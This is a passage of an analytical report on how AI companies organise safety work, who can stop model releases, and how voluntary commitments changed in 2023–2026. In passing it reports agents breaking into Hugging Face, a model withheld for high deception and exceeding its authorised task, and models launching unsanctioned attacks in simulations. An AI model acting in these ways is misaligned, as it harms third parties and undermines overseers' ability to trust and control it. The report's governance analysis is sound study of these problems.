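Neither arrangement protects an individual who objects. In August 2024, when OpenAI's Preparedness and AGI Readiness teams both still existed, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said that an investigation had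 found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Both statements could be true. European data protection officers are legally protected from dismissal for doing their job, but moving safety researchers between departments gives them no comparable protection.

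A central team should also be better at seeing how risks combine. Suppose a cyber specialist accepts a model's hacking skill because the model normally follows instructions, while an alignment specialist accepts that the model sometimes ignores instructions, because it seems to have few means of doing harm. Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but someone has to consider them together to see the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had both the hacking skill and the disregard for limits.

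OpenAI answers that the research leaders all report to Jain, who can make the comparison. This reply is fair as far as it goes, since the argument shows that someone needs an overall view but not that everyone must be in one team. But a manager sees mainly what subordinates choose to pass up. If the specialists each report that their own risk is acceptable, Jain would need staff with the time and technical knowledge to look for problems in how the risks combine. That is a reason to keep at least a small central group, even if most of the testing happens elsewhere.

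Central teams also have a weakness, which The Next Web describes in its case for the new structure. They can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments are not building the model.

### Closeness to engineering and speed

The case for embedding safety staff is that they can give advice earlier. At older technology companies, such advice often came too late to be much use. Chen told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Brockman made a similar argument about the changes to Preparedness, saying in a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* that they would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

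The idea was not new at OpenAI. After Superalignment closed in 2024, the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was sympathetic to the move because it would no longer keep safety researchers isolated, but acknowledged that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

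Embedding safety staff helps most with fixing problems. An engineer who sits with the training team can notice that a new reward is teaching the model to hide its mistakes, and can change the reward the same day. That closeness is a handicap when deciding whether the repaired model is safe enough, because the engineer would be assessing their own group's work under their own group's deadline. A company could embed the people who fix problems and put the people who judge the results in a separate team. That would resolve much of the disagreement over central and distributed teams, although the two groups would compete for the same scarce specialists.

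Chen also gave speed as a reason in his memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. A central team that needs three weeks to examine a model can handle one release a month. If there were four, models would have to wait for review, and product managers would have reason to complain.

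Embedding safety staff can reduce the wait for an evaluation to begin, but some evaluations take weeks wherever the evaluators sit, particularly uplift studies with human participants. Embedding also gives the company more groups to coordinate, a difficulty Chen described and dealt with by putting one executive over both research and safety. The faster cadence was also OpenAI's own decision. A company that designs its safety organisation to keep up with that cadence takes for granted that it should move that fast, which safety staff might want to question.

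Events since the July changes do not settle the argument. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The Next Web points out that something inside OpenAI still worked, regardless of how the company was organised. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the new structure had been in place for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to judge it.

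The effects of structure are also hard to separate from the effects of losing people, because frequent changes of leadership would disrupt safety work whether teams were central or embedded. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures in the summer of 2026 among people who had led safety and ethics work: Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Many commercial executives left around the same time, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One source told Axios that the wider clear-out was a long-overdue removal of weak leaders, but a source quoted by the Financial Times described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not paying enough attention.

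### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Reporters have covered OpenAI's reorganisations much more closely than those of its rivals, so any comparison is rough. Anthropic has several specialised central safety teams, each with its own leader, including teams for alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing dangerous capabilities. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his farewell letter, in which he wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say exactly why he was leaving.

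Google DeepMind has long had a dedicated research team for AGI safety and alignment. In 2024 that team also tested models for dangerous capabilities, so it both researched the safety of future systems and assessed current ones. OpenAI had given these jobs to two separate teams, Superalignment and Preparedness.

Meta moved the members of its Responsible AI team into other teams in November 2023, for nearly the same reason that Chen gave at OpenAI in 2026. Nobody outside the company could check how much time they still spent on safety.

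xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only two or three safety staff, according to a count from March 2026. That is too few to test every kind of risk, whether they work as one central team or are embedded in other teams.

### How many people work on safety

In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that four companies employ about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three, which leaves roughly 170 at the other two companies combined. The estimate excludes safety researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes.

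Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified in the court case between Musk and Altman that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a dispatch from the courtroom, lists the teams he counted: Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, a model policy team that writes the specification for model behaviour, and teams that carry out investigations. Kolter also said that other teams had taken on some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

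OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). An organisation chart by Palazzolo (2026), last updated in July, gives the same round number. Two hundred safety employees would be 4.4 per cent of that total, or about one in 22.

The share also depends on hiring that has little to do with safety. If OpenAI hired 500 salespeople and changed nothing else, it would fall from 4.4 to 4 per cent. The company planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. At that size, 200 safety staff would make up 2.5 per cent of the company, and OpenAI would need about 356 to keep the share at 4.4 per cent. A better denominator would be the number of people who develop models, since the safety staff have to examine what those people produce. The share would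 then be higher than 4.4 per cent, perhaps much higher, but the published figures do not count model developers separately.

The numerator is just as uncertain. Kolter's list does not mention the security staff who protect model weights, though they belong to the safety function as this report defines it. It may also leave out contractors who review harmful content, outside testers, and engineers who spend one day a week on safety. But it includes the alignment team, whose training methods make models more useful as well as safer. A critic of OpenAI could count only the people who test for catastrophic risks, while a defender could include everyone who has ever improved how a model refuses requests. Embedding makes the count more uncertain, because a company that spreads safety work across many jobs can honestly report a very large or very small number.

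Published research gives another rough measure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* drew its 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about one in eight. That is far higher than the share of staff who work on safety, but the set includes papers from universities as well as companies, and "reliability" covers work that any software firm would do for its customers. Companies also choose what to publish, so the share is a poor guide to how much safety research they do.

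Safety researchers need computing power as much as they need colleagues, but there is little public information about how much they get beyond the 2023 pledge and the accounts of people who say they were refused it. Headcounts don't reflect this access, even though two hundred researchers with a tenth of a company's chips could do far more than four hundred who have to wait for spare capacity.

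## Who inside a company can stop a release

Decision rights are recognised powers over whether, when and on what terms a company releases a model. The weakest is the right to give advice, which the person in charge must hear but does not have to follow. A sign-off requirement prevents a launch until a named person approves it. A veto lets its holder stop a launch that everyone else has approved.

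These rights are tested only when people inside the company disagree about a release. If the chief executive can replace an official who refuses to sign, that official can only advise against the release and delay it.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, went through most of the stages that companies now describe in their frontier safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and many developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one.

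OpenAI first tests a model's capabilities, then compares the results with the two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical. It may not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical it also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. After internal evaluations in early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

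By then OpenAI had been adding safeguards for weeks. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that samples every token, or fragment of text, a model produces. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

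At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments advises on what safeguards a model needs and whether they are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts or rejects the group's recommendation and decides whether to launch. A committee of the board can review that decision, but only the board can overrule it.

OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers wider access within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Release decisions are therefore rarely a plain yes or no, and a safety team may win restrictions on a launch that it could not have prevented.

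Everything in this sequence depends on the first test. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Reviewers therefore had no warning to act on. The break-in also happened during testing, before any release decision was due. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation regulators expect, as something to aspire to.

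### What the three main frameworks say now

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

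Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

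Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models capable of automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a convincing case for their own safety, and it will then wait until it can do the same. Both conditions are hard to meet because companies know little about their rivals' unreleased models. Neither promise applies in the ordinary situation, where several developers are similarly advanced and some are careless, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

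Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide together whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two executives.

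The exception is a decision that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger to what rivals have already created. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report. This is a real check on the argument that a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. But the policy does not define how heavily a decision must rely on the argument to require this approval, and the executives who would need the approval are the first to judge whether it does.

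OpenAI has had its own exception for competition since April 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges whether these conditions hold. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI's exception needs the consent of fewer people than Anthropic's, but it requires the company to tell the public.

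Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. A designated internal body must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The current text, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), adds a section on governance, which the critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". The critique supports a stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

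All three companies revised their promises in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Ended its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Dropped |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed mass manipulation from the risks its framework tracks | Dropped |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its current security standard must stop | Weakened |
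| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation to its critical capabilities | Added |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its unconditional promise to pause with conditional ones | Weakened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Began regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | Added |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers | Added |
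| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance got them | Weakened |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Made the new monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models | Added |

Anthropic's record of changes is long partly because the company publishes them in detail, so a simple count would penalise the company that discloses most. Some changes are also defensible. Anthropic says it dropped its earlier fixed lists of controls for future models because they proved too rigid, and few people would want a company to run an obsolete test just because it had promised to. The handling of manipulation is harder to defend. OpenAI decided to address it through its rules for users five months before *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind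 was adding it to its framework. The two companies were looking at similar models, so at least one of them had misjudged where the risk belonged.

Overall, companies have moved from promising outcomes to promising procedures. Anthropic once said it would not build a dangerous model without adequate protection. It now says it will explain publicly, every three to six months, whether and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can check more easily whether a report appeared than whether protection was "adequate", but a company can honestly report a serious danger and still release the model.

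Companies can also rewrite these frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board could change a policy it found too restrictive, though it would have to publish the new version by the day it took effect. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves the company free to set its own definitions of catastrophic risk in the Preparedness Framework. Where a law requires a framework, as in California, a company has less freedom to ignore the one it has published.

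### The committee and the trust

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after the company announced that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when the board made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The board also gave it the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

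The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated mission against profit. OpenAI had started as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. Both obtained conditions from OpenAI in return.

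The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although it owned only about 26 per cent of the shares. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

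On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the three companies, because it covers releases specifically and officials with legal powers hold OpenAI to the terms. Its weakness is the people who exercise it. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the same person could approve a commercial plan at one meeting and judge its safety at the next. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for test results, because part-time directors cannot test a model themselves.

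Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence who runs the company, but it has no general right to block a model. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 so that its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, would eventually choose a majority of the directors. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees receive regular briefings and can ask for outside reviews. Their approval is necessary only when the marginal risk argument plays a major part. The original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects investors against a rogue trust but leaves the trustees weakest in a serious conflict with investors.

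### November 2023: a board against its company

OpenAI's board had already tried to use its formal authority against its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its power to do so, because the board governed the charity that controlled the business, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, did not have a board seat.

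Within days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

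The board had real power over the company, but the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and a rival employer with enough money and computing power was ready to hire nearly all of them. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that employees had little reason to side with them. A board that had published a clear account of a dangerous model might have kept more support, so the episode does not show that formal authority is worthless when investors and staff oppose it.

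The dispute was also not about a particular release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If she is right, the directors could not have judged a release properly, whatever their powers.

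The Safety and Security Committee can now stop a model's release without firing anyone. This is a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, so the veto is easier to use. Executives, staff and investors still have leverage, however, and a committee that blocked an important product against their wishes could end up in the same position as the 2023 board.

### Releases that companies stopped

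On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, said the model had not quite met the bar. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, notes that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

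The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. It became public the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which counts against any suggestion that the decision was publicity for a supposedly fearsome product. The damage was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

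Jain's team found the problem and the launch did not happen, which shows that an unfavourable alignment test can change a launch plan at OpenAI even a few weeks before the date. The case is also modest evidence against the prediction that safety staff would lose influence after the July reorganisation placed them under the head of research.

But it is weak evidence of who had the authority. Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. She may have refused to sign off, she may have advised Altman and he agreed at once, or the board's committee may have insisted. The announcement would have been the same in each case. Only a case in which the chief executive wanted to launch and somebody else prevented it could show that a veto works, and a company has good reason to keep such a dispute private. Outsiders also hear less about cases where reviewers object and the launch goes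 ahead.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6 Astra's successor does not establish that its standard for release is right, either. On the day OpenAI announced the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, creating fake identities and sending malicious code to open-source projects. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving the successor but argues that no private company should be making the choice, because each has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market and a cautious company cannot force its rivals to be cautious too.

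Anthropic is a second example. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

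Both companies stopped something even though they were preparing to sell shares to the public. This is evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument in February that it is not viable for a developer to pause alone, since OpenAI did so in August while its closest rival carried on. However, the pauses were short or reversible, and in Anthropic's case the chief executive publicly represented the decision. His willingness to stop a release does not show whether anyone else could have stopped one he wanted.

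### Staff who disagree

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its own reviewers. Until May 2024, OpenAI could pressure former employees to keep quiet. Vox reported that month that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left over his concerns about safety, refused to sign and said the shares had made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

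Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them. Even if OpenAI never took back any shares, the threat could have kept people from speaking, because they had no way of knowing that it hadn't.

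On 4 June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

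In its current policy, Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public, and that it will never bar people from disclosing that such a clause exists. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the report is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. At OpenAI, staff can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework under a separate policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

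None of this gives employees a right to appeal against a release. An Anthropic employee can complain that the company skipped a required assessment, but has no breach to report if they think it did every assessment and reached a reckless conclusion. They can object during the internal review of a risk report, but the board and the Trust receive that feedback with the decision, after executives have made it. It is also hard to judge from a written policy how well employees are protected from retaliation, because a company can usually give another reason for a dismissal. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited the handling of sensitive information.

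Outside assessors may give staff another way to raise objections. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing people from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking with employees, resolving disputes and publishing findings. An assessor who can talk to the engineers may learn of an objection that never reached the board, and may be able to publish it, but OpenAI still decides whether to release.

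## Public statements and voluntary commitments

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its board agrees, but a promise made in public, to a government or alongside competitors, ought to be harder to abandon. Since March 2023, researchers, companies and states have issued many documents about the risks of AI. Press reports often call them all pledges, although some contain no promises.

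An open statement is a text that people sign to express a view or make a demand. An intergovernmental declaration records what states have agreed at a meeting, such as the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. A company commitment is a specific promise about the company's own conduct that the law does not require it to keep. A signed access agreement lets a named outside body test a developer's models.

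| Instrument | Who signs | What they promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statement | Individuals | Usually nothing, because they are asking others to act | Nobody | Nothing |
| Intergovernmental declaration | States | Shared aims, sometimes a report or another meeting | Other states, informally | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Company commitment | Companies, often beside a government | Tests, safeguards or publications | Journalists, academics and campaigners | Bad publicity |
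| Signed access agreement | A developer and a tester | Access to models, and confidentiality | The tester | The arrangement ends, or the tester uses whatever remedy the contract allows |

Access agreements are the easiest to verify because a tester knows immediately whether it can use the model. Company commitments cover far more of what a company does, but usually nobody is responsible for checking them.

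### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

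No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, but outsiders could not confirm this, so even a company that did pause would have struggled to prove it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research. But the signatories also wanted time for companies to agree on safety rules and for governments to build regulators, and neither required a more capable model.

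The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not commit their companies to any action.

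About a week later, Britain announced that it would host the first AI safety summit, where it later launched its AI Safety Institute. The statement probably helped by letting ministers discuss extinction without sounding eccentric. It can't have been the only cause, since Britain had already announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April. The pause letter is harder to connect with any particular institution.

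On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, on superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Prince Harry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all agreed in 2023 that extinction was a serious risk, did not sign. A prohibition would have stopped work their companies were doing. The statement did not lead to a ban or a new institution.

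### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

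Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having committed to test it. For the September group, which included Palantir and Salesforce, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Most of these companies were unlikely to surpass GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to very little.

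The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which made part of the commitments mandatory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

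One of the commitments was to establish or join a forum for sharing information about safety. Within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to implement a frontier safety framework. Such a forum can spread a good testing method quickly, because its members employ the people who would use the method. But it depends on its members' cooperation, so it is badly placed to expose a member that breaks a promise.

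### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

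The Seoul promise is stronger than anything the White House obtained, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move an inconvenient one and still claim to have kept its word. Anthropic signed the Seoul text, and its retreat in February 2026 from an unconditional promise to pause is hard to reconcile with an ordinary reading of it. The signatories had not appointed anyone to decide whether the retreat was a breach.

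### Promises to slow down in 2026

By 2026 much of the debate concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human help. In June Anthropic published an account by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of its own progress towards this. The company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, according to Fortune (2026), and its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic wanted the industry to be able to pause together, but said a pause would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

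In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not believe that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. He also thought a pause was impossible because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

AI staff then asked the US government, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported on the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and that the means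 to slow down together did not exist.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Giansiracusa had predicted a different response from Musk, but praising Amodei's essay did not commit either man to its proposals.

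In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a period after training when a company may not use its new model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the difficulty of balancing safety with investor pressure. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period, and that even a short delay would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

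The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the range Amodei recommends. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and so fall under the rule.

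Anthropic also postponed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

The largest joint commitment of the year was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, frontier developers under the accord should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.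 Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

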